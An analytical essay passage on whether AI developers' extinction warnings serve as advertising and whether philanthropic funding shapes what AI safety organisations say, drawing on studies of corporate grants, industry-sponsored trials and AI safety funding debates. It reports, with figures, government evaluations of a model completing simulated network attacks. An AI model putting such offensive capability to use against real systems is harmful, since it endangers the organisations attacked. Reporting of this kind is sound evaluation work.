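Olson found the evidence "unsettling" but also saw a marketing strategy, and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. She wrote that it was hard to tell without access to the model how far the warnings strayed into scaremongering. The developer Willison (2026) sided with Anthropic in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

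Government testers soon had better evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

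A newer version did better in May, finishing the same attack in six of ten attempts and also a second attack that the original had failed to complete, Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and both models had substantially exceeded the institute's forecast of how fast hacking skills would grow, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

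So Anthropic had not invented the danger. This counts against the prediction that advertisers exaggerate but does not refute the advertising explanation, because a real ability makes a better advertisement than an imaginary one. A security team would pay for the same skill that makes Mythos dangerous. Anthropic also gained publicity and a central place in an alliance of some of the world's largest companies, seven months before its share sale.

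The delay lasted only two months. According to the unofficial site mythos.one, Anthropic offered the public a model of this class on 9 June, under the name Claude Fable 5, with a safeguard that passes risky requests to a weaker model. Still, going without general sales for that long could have been expensive if companies earn most of their money from a frontier model before competitors catch up. For that reason, Mythos Preview is better evidence of caution than GPT-2, although nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the company lost.

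### Do warnings raise a company's value?

The advertising explanation would be much stronger if someone had shown that warnings attract money. No published study appears to measure how risk statements affect a developer's valuation. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence for the broader claim that talk of extinction had increased hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but the argument can be judged on its own merits.

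A lack of data is part of the problem. While the leading developers were private, investors valued them only every few months, when they raised money. Anthropic's shares have had a market price since November 2026, so a researcher could now compare the price before and after each warning. Even then, the result would be hard to interpret. In the Mythos announcement, for example, Anthropic said both that its model was dangerous and that it was far better than the last one.

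### Do distant dangers crowd out present ones?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction explanation more directly. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

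The headlines about extinction increased fears of catastrophe, raising the rating of AI's capability to cause one by 0.25 points on a five-point scale in the third experiment. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants thought more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment.

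These experiments measure how warnings affect the people who hear them, not why people give them. A company could try to distract the public and fail, or distract it without meaning to. Survey participants can also rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them, whereas legislators have limited time and funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, notes that the experiments leave open how warnings affect institutions' use of that time and money.

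The critics who revived the objection in 2026 are mostly concerned with institutions. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in September that talk of extinction was again pushing aside "safety-critical risks that exist today". Her main example, in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), was military AI, which is already used to kill people. Meredith Whittaker made a similar complaint that summer, saying that the real danger lies in the present. Nobody can rebut either complaint with an opinion survey, because voters could remain worried about surveillance while their governments held summits about extinction.

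The evidence from governments' actions is mixed. Kayser-Bril notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement in September 2023 and moments later praised voluntary rules designed by American companies. Within months, he adds, she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence is suggestive, but it does not show that the warnings caused the weakening. For the United States, Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite California, where the governor signed laws on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk.

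The companies have also warned about nearer dangers. In January 2026 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and the Mythos announcement was about flaws in software that people use today. These warnings fit badly with the idea that companies want the public looking at the far future. But they don't cover the military uses that Shoker has in mind.

A company that wanted to keep the public calm might find extinction a fairly safe subject. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. But Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew a quick response from lawmakers, so the subject may be less safe than it was.

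### Three replies, and the tobacco comparison

Defenders of the companies often reply that people worried about AI before the companies existed. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement says its authors told Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. This shows that the industry didn't invent the fear, but a company can still use that fear to sell its product.

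The reply works better for people who spoke before they had a company. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he addressed Congress in 2023, by the supplement's account, he left that threat out and listed privacy, disinformation and economic disruption among his concerns. Someone who used extinction only as a sales pitch would be more likely to raise it before Congress than before he had a company to promote. But Altman signed the extinction statement the same year, so he may have left the threat out because of what he thought Congress wanted to hear.

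Another reply is that academics with no stake in the companies share the worry. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. Since the worry is common among these academics, some executives probably hold it too. That makes sincere belief more plausible in general, but it doesn't show which executives are sincere.

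Defenders of AI executives point out that companies normally play down danger, but critics cite the same fact. Kayser-Bril, who works for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes a December 1953 meeting of American cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They decided to call for more evidence on smoking rather than attack the existing evidence directly, and "more research is needed" became the industry's stock answer. The nuclear industry also minimised its risks. AI executives instead talk up the risks of their products, which their defenders take as a sign that they mean what they say and Kayser-Bril takes to be a new strategy for avoiding regulation.

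The contrast alone doesn't support either conclusion. Cigarette companies faced evidence of present harm, and the victims could sue, whereas extinction from AI is a future risk that nobody can sue over. When the harm is current, technology companies can sound much like cigarette makers. In Kayser-Bril's own example, a March 2026 trial over addictive design, experts from Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against their products was too weak. Another difference is that the danger of cigarettes does nothing to sell them, while the danger of AI often comes from the same abilities that make it useful.

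If warning of extinction reliably sold AI, most companies that profit from AI would do it, but several of their leaders have played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most developers depend on, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. These statements suggest that alarm is not an obvious route to profit. They don't rule out advertising as Anthropic's motive, because a reputation for caution may be worth more to Anthropic than to a chipmaker. But companies can also advertise how powerful their AI is without mentioning extinction, for instance by promising to automate office work, and that gives lawmakers less reason to stop them.

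### A company can profit from a warning and mean it

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he insisted that his colleagues' fear was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replied that alarm can also serve as advertising, whether or not anyone intends it. A company that sincerely wants to make AI safe also benefits when its warnings attract worried researchers, because it needs them to do the work.

Finding that a company benefits from warning can weaken the warning as evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't by itself show that the company is insincere. If warnings brought no benefit, only sincere companies would give them. In the earlier example, half of all companies were sincere, and a warning raised the chance of sincerity only to 60% because insincere companies had other reasons to warn. If insincere companies warned as often as sincere ones, the chance would stay at 50% and a warning would be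 worthless as evidence of sincerity. The chance would fall below 50% only if insincere companies warned more often.

Sincere people might warn less if they thought that warnings did harm. *Nature*'s editors argued in 2023 that doomsday talk about AI encourages nations to race to develop it. A company that agreed with them and put safety first might say less in public, while a company looking for investors would have no such reason to hold back.

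## Do organisations repeat the views of those who fund them?

A research group funded by grants has no product to advertise, so several of the motives that critics attribute to AI companies don't apply to it. But it does need money, often from people with firm views. If the group publicly agrees with its funder, either the funder chose a group that already agreed (selection) or the money changed what the group says (influence). Influence makes the statement partly the funder's opinion rather than entirely the group's own. Most of the research on distinguishing selection from influence concerns companies that give money to charities and scientists.

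### How money can align what people say

Funders rarely support people they think are wrong. The Mobil Foundation, the oil company's charitable arm, explained most of its planned grants for 1994 under the heading "Benefits to Mobil". For example, it recommended $15,000 for the Academy of Natural Sciences because the academy might challenge the US Environmental Protection Agency behind the scenes on whether science supported a regulation. The grant made sense for Mobil even if nobody at the academy changed their mind. *Hall of Mirrors*, a study of corporate giving by Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), describes this document among several cases.

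Funders can influence applicants before giving them any money, because applicants write for the person who will read the application. A group that works on software security might describe the same project to one funder as protection against rogue AI and to another as protection against criminals. Applicants thus adopt the funder's framing, which is its way of describing a problem and ranking its parts. At first only the wording changes, but a group that wins the grant then has to hire people and report results according to that framing.

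After an organisation receives money, its staff may avoid offending the donor even if nobody asks them to. Coca-Cola's foundation gave an unconditional $1 million to an American association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to call the evidence "unclear". Save the Children stopped campaigning for taxes on sugary drinks in 2010, the year after it received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo.

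Donors can also drop groups that disagree with them. The St. Louis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had criticised fossil fuels in comments to the EPA. When it asked the coal company Peabody about a missing grant, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends". A group that loses its funding may have to cut staff or close, and the remaining groups will then seem to agree with one another more than the whole field did.

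Journalists, campaigners and lawyers uncovered these cases because something looked wrong, so the cases don't tell us how common such behaviour is.

Sociologists have more general theories of why organisations give way. One is resource dependence, which Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) set out in *The External Control of Organizations*. It holds that whoever controls something an organisation needs can constrain its behaviour, especially if the organisation can't get it elsewhere. Most organisations depend on several others that want different things, so they can't satisfy everyone. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, examined how researchers in 29 journals had used the book and found that most cited it only in passing. Those who tested its predictions about mergers, alliances and boards of directors largely confirmed them, but these predictions concern business strategy rather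 than what people say in public.

Organisations can also become alike by imitation. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published 1983) describes three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from those with power over an organisation, such as a government that funds it. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells the example of WNET, a New York television station with government funding. Powell (2023) conceded in a lecture also called *The Iron Cage Revisited* that this sounds like resource dependence. The other two pressures don't need a funder. Organisations copy one another when nobody is sure what success looks like, and professionals with the same training carry the same ideas from one employer to the next. Two research groups might therefore agree with a funder because all three hire from the same circle, and they would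 probably still agree if the grants stopped.

### Grants and comments on US regulations

Bertrand and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to separate these explanations. They asked whether companies' grants to nonprofits affect who comments on proposed American federal rules and what they write. Federal agencies must publish most new rules in draft, invite public comments and consider them before finalising the rule. An official who discounts a company's comments as self-interested may trust a charity that makes the same argument.

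The study used comments that organisations posted on the government website regulations.gov from 2003 to 2016. It traced grants through tax forms on which foundations must list every grant above $5,000. It found foundations for 532 of 1,397 large companies and matched their grants to about 11,000 nonprofits that had commented on at least one rule. The study misses money that companies or their executives gave directly, because the forms don't include it.

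For each company, nonprofit and year, the researchers recorded whether both had commented on the same rule. This happened in 0.175% of more than 122 million combinations, many of which pair organisations with nothing in common. The table shows how much higher the chance was if the company had given the nonprofit a grant that year or the year before.

| What the researchers controlled for | Increase in percentage points | Increase relative to the 0.175% average |
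|---|---|---|
| The year | 1.167 | 667% |
| The year, and how active each company and each nonprofit is in general | 0.727 | 415% |
| The year, and the usual behaviour of each company–nonprofit pair | 0.133 | 76% |
| The pair, and how active each company and each nonprofit was in each year | 0.080 | 46% |

The first figure is hard to interpret because drug companies tend to fund health charities, and both will comment on health rules whether or not the company donates. The third row deals with this by comparing each pair of company and nonprofit only with itself in other years. It gives the study's main result, which is that a nonprofit is 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if that company recently donated to it. That is about one extra case for every 750 combinations.

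The association in the third row is nearly nine-tenths smaller than in the first. Much of the difference is probably due to selection, or interests that the pair would have shared anyway. But comparing a pair with itself over time can also hide influence. If a company funds a charity every year and the charity defends it every year, the method cannot detect even a large effect, because neither the funding nor the defence varies.

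With the strictest controls, grants made just before a comment predicted it, but grants made just after did not. If a steady common interest were the full explanation, the later grants would have predicted it about as well. The result also counts against the idea that companies mostly reward nonprofits for comments they have already made.

However, the timing of a grant cannot show that it changed anyone's mind. Large companies employ people to watch the agencies every day, so a company may see a rule coming and give money to nonprofits that already agree with the company on that subject. A nonprofit's opinions may also shift for its own reasons at about the time the gift arrives, as Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018) acknowledged in an earlier version of *Hall of Mirrors*.

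To look for changes in content, the researchers turned each comment into a list of numbers that summarises which words it uses, giving more weight to words that few other documents contain. They measured the similarity of two comments by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is higher when the comments use related vocabulary in similar proportions. After a recent grant, a nonprofit's comment was 6.1% of a standard deviation more similar to its donor's than was usual for the same pair. When the researchers instead compared similar companies and nonprofits commenting to the same agency, the figure was 3.2%.

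Both effects are small and pass only the loosest conventional test of statistical significance. Since they are the main evidence against the idea that companies simply pick nonprofits at the moment the two agree, that idea remains plausible. To check that nonprofits were not using the same words to argue the opposite, the researchers scored how negative each comment was. They found no sign that grants went to nonprofits whose tone clashed with the donor's.

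Grants were also associated with what regulators wrote. When an agency finishes a rule, it publishes a discussion of the comments it received. If a company's recent grantee had also commented, that discussion was more similar to the company's own comment, by about 16% of a standard deviation. In those cases, agencies that usually name commenters also mentioned the company 33% more often. Controlling for the company's lobbying spending made almost no difference to these results. The comparison covers the agency's discussion, not the rule's legal text, so it shows that the company got more attention but not whether it got a better rule.

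### When every comment is sincere

Bertrand and colleagues say their results could mean that nonprofits sell their comments or, more benignly, that grants change nobody's opinion and only pay for like-minded nonprofits to be heard.

Even if a company funds only organisations that already agree with it, a regulator can be misinformed. Suppose 20 charities have an opinion on a proposed rule. Ten agree with a company and ten disagree, and none can afford to write a comment without a grant. The company funds the ten that agree. The regulator then receives ten sincere letters supporting the company's position and none opposing it, and may conclude that charities support it. If the regulator knew who had paid for the letters, it could allow for that. Some companies see an advantage in hiding their role. When the chemical company Monsanto was paying grantees to argue against a ban on its weedkiller,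 one of its executives wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background".

Grantees can believe everything they say while the balance of opinion in a field still reflects what funders care about. Agreement among ten groups with the same funder is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten groups with separate funders, even if every group is sincere.

Comments are poor evidence of whether nonprofits stay silent, because silence leaves no document. The 2018 version of the study includes an indirect check. If companies mostly paid critics to keep quiet, grants should have produced the least shared commenting on subjects where a nonprofit usually speaks up, but Bertrand and colleagues found the most on those subjects. They regard this as suggestive, and the check would miss a nonprofit that dropped one awkward topic but kept commenting on others.

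### The comparison with medicine

Medical researchers can study the effect of funding more directly, because most published trials name their sponsor and many address similar questions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

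The results are risk ratios. A ratio of 1 would mean that industry studies were as likely as the others to have a given outcome.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other funding | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
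| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 60 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that about 80 of every 100 industry studies did. The figure for harms comes from four papers and is too uncertain to show anything. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

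Bad methods don't seem to explain the difference. Industry studies did as well as the others on the standard checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). Sponsors can also influence the published evidence by selectively reporting good results, according to the university news site YFile, but the reviewers did not find more of this in industry studies. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that there was no validated way to detect such "subtle but systematic biases". Part of the gap may arise because companies have good reason to pay for trials they expect to succeed.

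The last row of the table is the most relevant to public statements. Industry studies were less likely to reach conclusions that matched their own results, which suggests that some of the bias enters when people describe what they found. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, an analysis of animal experiments on cholesterol drugs, found a similar pattern. The industry studies measured smaller benefits, yet 18 of 19 drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 of the other studies, though that difference could be due to chance. The larger benefits in the other studies are also a reason not to assume that researchers without a commercial sponsor are unbiased, since they may need striking results for their careers.

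### Funders with no product to sell

Private foundations are at least as selective as companies about whom they fund. Part of their staff's job is to choose projects that serve the foundation's aims, so we should expect a foundation and its grantees to agree even if no grantee has ever changed what it says to please the foundation.

Dependence can also influence organisations when the funder has no product to sell. Pfeffer and Salancik reported that American defence contractors that depended more on government business responded more favourably to women seeking jobs, as equal-opportunity rules required. Israeli managers whose firms sold more to the government were willing to give up a larger return to invest in an area the government wanted to develop. In both studies the firms were accommodating the government's policy aims, though the government, unlike a foundation, was a customer with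 legal powers.

A foundation has less motive to mislead than a drug company does. The company gains from a weak rule even if the charity defending that rule is wrong. A foundation that wants to reduce a danger wastes its money if grantees misjudge that danger to please it, so it has more reason to pay for criticism. How much criticism it funds depends on its staff, who may have published opinions and past grants to defend. Applicants also have to guess how much disagreement a funder will tolerate, and cautious ones may guess too low even when the funder is open-minded.

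Secrecy is less of a problem when a foundation publishes its grants, because readers can find out who paid for a report and adjust their trust in it. But few will look, and a published list doesn't show which applicants were turned down.

None of these numbers can be applied to statements about AI risk, because the 76% is for companies and nonprofits commenting on regulations, and the risk ratios are for tests of products that the sponsor sells. In *Hall of Mirrors*, grants seemed to have less effect on whether a nonprofit commented if it was a research or policy group. That is mildly reassuring about groups that study AI, but the difference was at best marginally significant.

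Resource dependence implies that it matters more whether a grantee could find the money elsewhere. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* offers a hint of this in medicine. Among its industry-sponsored trials, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those with industry money alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Companies may share the cost of the trials they are less sure about, so this doesn't show that a second funder makes researchers more independent. Still, a group with several funders can risk annoying one of them, which is harder in a field where one donor supplies more than half the money, as Coefficient Giving appears to do in AI safety.

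## Has funding shaped what AI safety organisations say about risk?

Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding is shrinking, even though its giving has more than doubled in a year. The table shows Manifund's estimates, which are based largely on public figures. They may count some money twice, because some of the funders give to each other.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) |
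|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 to 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |

Longview's range comes from two versions of Manifund's list, and the higher number assumes that Longview kept giving at the pace it set in the first half of the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since recommended about twice as much as Manifund expected. With the smaller funders included, Coefficient Giving provided a little over 70% of the total in 2025 and should provide 55–60% in 2026.

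The people who judge applications are also concentrated at one funder. Manifund counts about 110 staff working on AI safety grants across the funders it lists, and 70 work for Coefficient Giving. To speed up decisions, Coefficient Giving now usually requires active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated the grant. It also helps start organisations, and recently approved $160 million for a new alignment research group called Resolution. A group that exists because of a funder will probably share the funder's view from the start, without anyone having changed their mind.

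Most of this money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. In 2024 Good Ventures pulled out of several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and declined to enter others, such as research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, apologised to the groups affected and called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. In October 2025 he announced that Good Ventures was now open to that research and to a wider range of conservative-leaning AI policy work.

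A funder this large could distort what a whole field says, but its critics disagree about the direction. Some think the money rewards people for sounding alarmed, and others think it rewards them for sounding less alarmed.

### The complaint that money rewards alarm

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam". A timeline here is a forecast of when AI will match people at most mental work. Taylor argued that predicting an early date attracts money and attention, so such predictions could spread even if the evidence for them were poor.

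One critic objected that "scam" was the wrong word for honest reasoning with an unconscious bias. The critic also noted that most of the people they knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits, and that many of Taylor's targets were professors. This reasonably answers the suspicion that these people were selling products, but nonprofits also have donors to please. Short timelines have held up well since 2019, and Coefficient Giving cites this as one reason for spending faster.

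The best-known version of the complaint is Brendan Bordelon's Politico investigation of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Horizon pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI each had a Horizon fellow in their office. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network's concern with extinction would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy.

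Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He said it also funded many AI policy groups that did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the institute did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. But in a 2022 document that Bordelon found, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. This looks like mild selection, with no sign that any fellow changed their opinions for the salary.

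The RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, is a similar case. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI. On 19 April Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of another philanthropic network and wrote that he had already shown it to about 40 congressional staff. RAND said that no funder could influence its analysis. Alstott had probably held the plan's main ideas for some time, since he had already shown it to so many people, even though the timing of the grant looks suspicious. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was also a prominent figure in effective altruism, a movement closely tied to Open Philanthropy. A funder worried about AI had clear reasons to choose RAND, but it is harder to show that the grant changed RAND's position.

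Open Philanthropy had also provided almost all the funding for CSET, the think tank that published *Decoding Intentions*, including $55 million before it opened in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and pointed out that some of its researchers emphasised harms AI was already causing. Still, the funding is relevant when CSET writes about how AI companies can prove their good intentions, because its main donor had a strong interest in the subject and ties to two of the companies.

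The complaint has since spread to journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* examined a fellowship for reporters funded by similar donors. The coverage it lists includes a positive review of a book that accuses AI companies of risking human extinction, but also a piece called "ChatGPT and the end of learning", a subject closer to the harms that critics say the donors neglect.

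### The complaint that money rewards restraint

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, thinks the pressure goes the other way. In a 2024 exchange there, he described Open Philanthropy as unwilling to fund people who might say strange or controversial things in public. He believed it would never state this condition openly, but would give less and less money to groups that didn't take the hint. He also thought it wouldn't fund policy work that was even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz was a major donor to the Democratic Party.

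Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025) introduces a podcast interview in which Habryka argued that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around late 2023. After that, he said, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Habryka labelled his comments as speculation, although he was confident of the general trend, and he had lost funding from Open Philanthropy himself. The introduction acknowledges that the interview was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response.

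Another participant in the LessWrong exchange alleged, more specifically, that Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several attempts to explain the dangers of AI plainly to policymakers because it thought the people involved were too inexperienced. The participant conceded that there was a real trade-off, since few people understood both the technology and Washington, and that the blocking had become less severe.

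Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, wrote that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence with AI companies, according to *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*. If the motive she suspected were common, it would seriously bias grantees' public demands, which would then depend partly on what AI companies would tolerate.

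The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction can support both complaints. Bordelon noted that Open Philanthropy had given the centre $5.2 million a few months before the statement came out. The LessWrong participant who complained of blocking suspected that the statement would never have appeared if Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, had been more involved in Open Philanthropy's circle, because he would have had to defend the idea in long documents and the culture would have discouraged him. A grant therefore doesn't show how much the funder influenced a particular statement, or even whether the funder would have preferred a quieter one.

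Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, answered several of these criticisms in late 2024. He wrote that most outside guesses about why it had rejected someone were wrong, and that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on major points, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk at all. He also thought that grantees criticised AI companies too rarely. A colleague collected examples of such criticism, but two of the writers included worked for a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded.

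Muehlhauser partly confirmed the complaint about conservative policy work. Good Ventures had told his team that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but he said the limits were much less strict than Habryka claimed. His team recommended such projects to other donors, and he thought good projects were scarcer than money. Habryka disagreed because he believed other donors rejected most of what Open Philanthropy sent them.

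Moskovitz also denied that he was mainly protecting his reputation. He said that some grants took his time and energy, and that he felt responsible for what he funded. But after Habryka described how Open Philanthropy's own staff felt about speaking freely, Moskovitz accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", and said that he had not intended it. Donors rarely admit this, so the admission is some of the better evidence of influence. However, he was relying on Habryka's description of the staff, and did not say which public statements, if any, had changed.

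In 2024 Habryka guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that Redwood Research could not have obtained money from Open Philanthropy if it had applied then. In 2026 Redwood won its large two-year grant from the same funder. That year Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme, and according to Manifund some of its first money came from Moskovitz. These cases show that a group can recover from being out of favour, and that Moskovitz was willing to fund a project run by one of his most persistent public critics. They don't prove that Habryka was wrong about 2024, because Good Ventures relaxed some of its limits in 2025.

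### How restraint could spread without an order

Matt Reardon, whose work Open Philanthropy has also funded, started a related debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought the funder and its grantees agreed that the ultimate goal was to prevent an existential catastrophe, but that grantees played this goal down to gain allies, status and reach. He worried that they would eventually lose sight of it.

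Reardon believed that a group could be 20% or 30% more explicit about the dangers that worried it without seriously risking its funding. He thought grantmakers and grantees were both going along with a shared mood in which talking plainly about one's motives seemed embarrassing and counterproductive. If he is right, much of the restraint comes from grantees misjudging what their funder wants, and the funder could reduce it by telling them.

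A reply in the same thread explained why the guesses might be cautious. Most nonprofit leaders worry about money even when nobody threatens to cut their funding, because they want to hire more people and hate firing anyone. They may also come to believe whatever is convenient. Boards then choose leaders who suit the funding available, and people with other goals become frustrated and leave.

The reply's author added that a shortage of money from funders worried about extinction can also make groups talk about extinction less. A group that doesn't trust those funders to keep supporting it will look for money elsewhere, often from people who find the subject odd. So a second donor might free a group from one funder's views while pushing it towards milder language.

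It is also hard for applicants to find out what a funder wants. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, complained that the large AI safety funders used no formal scoring criteria for most policy grants. In his earlier work on homelessness services, applicants could see how many points each achievement would earn, but he still did not know how many meetings or press citations his AI donors had expected from his group. He was also arguing for more spending on advocacy, which would have benefited organisations like his. But without written criteria, applicants have to infer what funders want mainly from which groups won grants last time, and they may copy how those groups talk.

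### A grantmaker's own view

In 2025 Muehlhauser published a personal estimate that was bleaker than the usual language of his employer, Coefficient Giving. He wrote that he had believed since 2010 that if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, "probably everyone dies (or is severely disempowered)". When Coefficient Giving explained its faster spending in 2026, it wrote that transformative AI might arrive soon and that the world was not ready.

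Muehlhauser was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who suspected that people close to the funder used gentler phrases because of what they could say in polite company. Muehlhauser thought he and Yudkowsky differed mainly over how confident anyone could be about a technology that did not yet exist. He distinguished his own reading of the arguments from the opinion he reached after giving weight to thoughtful people who disagreed. The second opinion was more agnostic and had not always been as high as "probably".

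The post shows that the funder's official wording is a poor guide to how frightened its individual staff are. It is also some evidence that the funder doesn't punish all blunt talk, since one of its senior grantmakers spoke bluntly in public and encouraged people who were more certain to make their case loudly. If he has held the view since 2010, he didn't adopt it to win a grant from Open Philanthropy, which didn't exist then.

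But Muehlhauser was free to say this partly because he recommended grants. An applicant hoping for one is less free to speak. There is also an innocent explanation for the gap between his wording and his employer's. An organisation whose staff disagree will tend to publish something milder than its most worried members believe.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit whose early donors included Elon Musk. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and in response Open Philanthropy offered general support and a partnership. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

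Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains the grant. The funder expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, above all from the chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety. It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups working only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage alignment research. Open Philanthropy also wanted the partnership to make concern about AI risk more respectable in the industry.

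When OpenAI started, it emphasised distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement. OpenAI may have changed its mind for its own reasons, or because of conversations with people in Open Philanthropy's circle. The published account doesn't show which. A comparison that began on the day of the grant would miss this change.

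The account disclosed unusually close relationships between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the account before publication. Disclosure let readers discount the funder's praise of OpenAI's leaders, but it did not make the funder's judgement independent.

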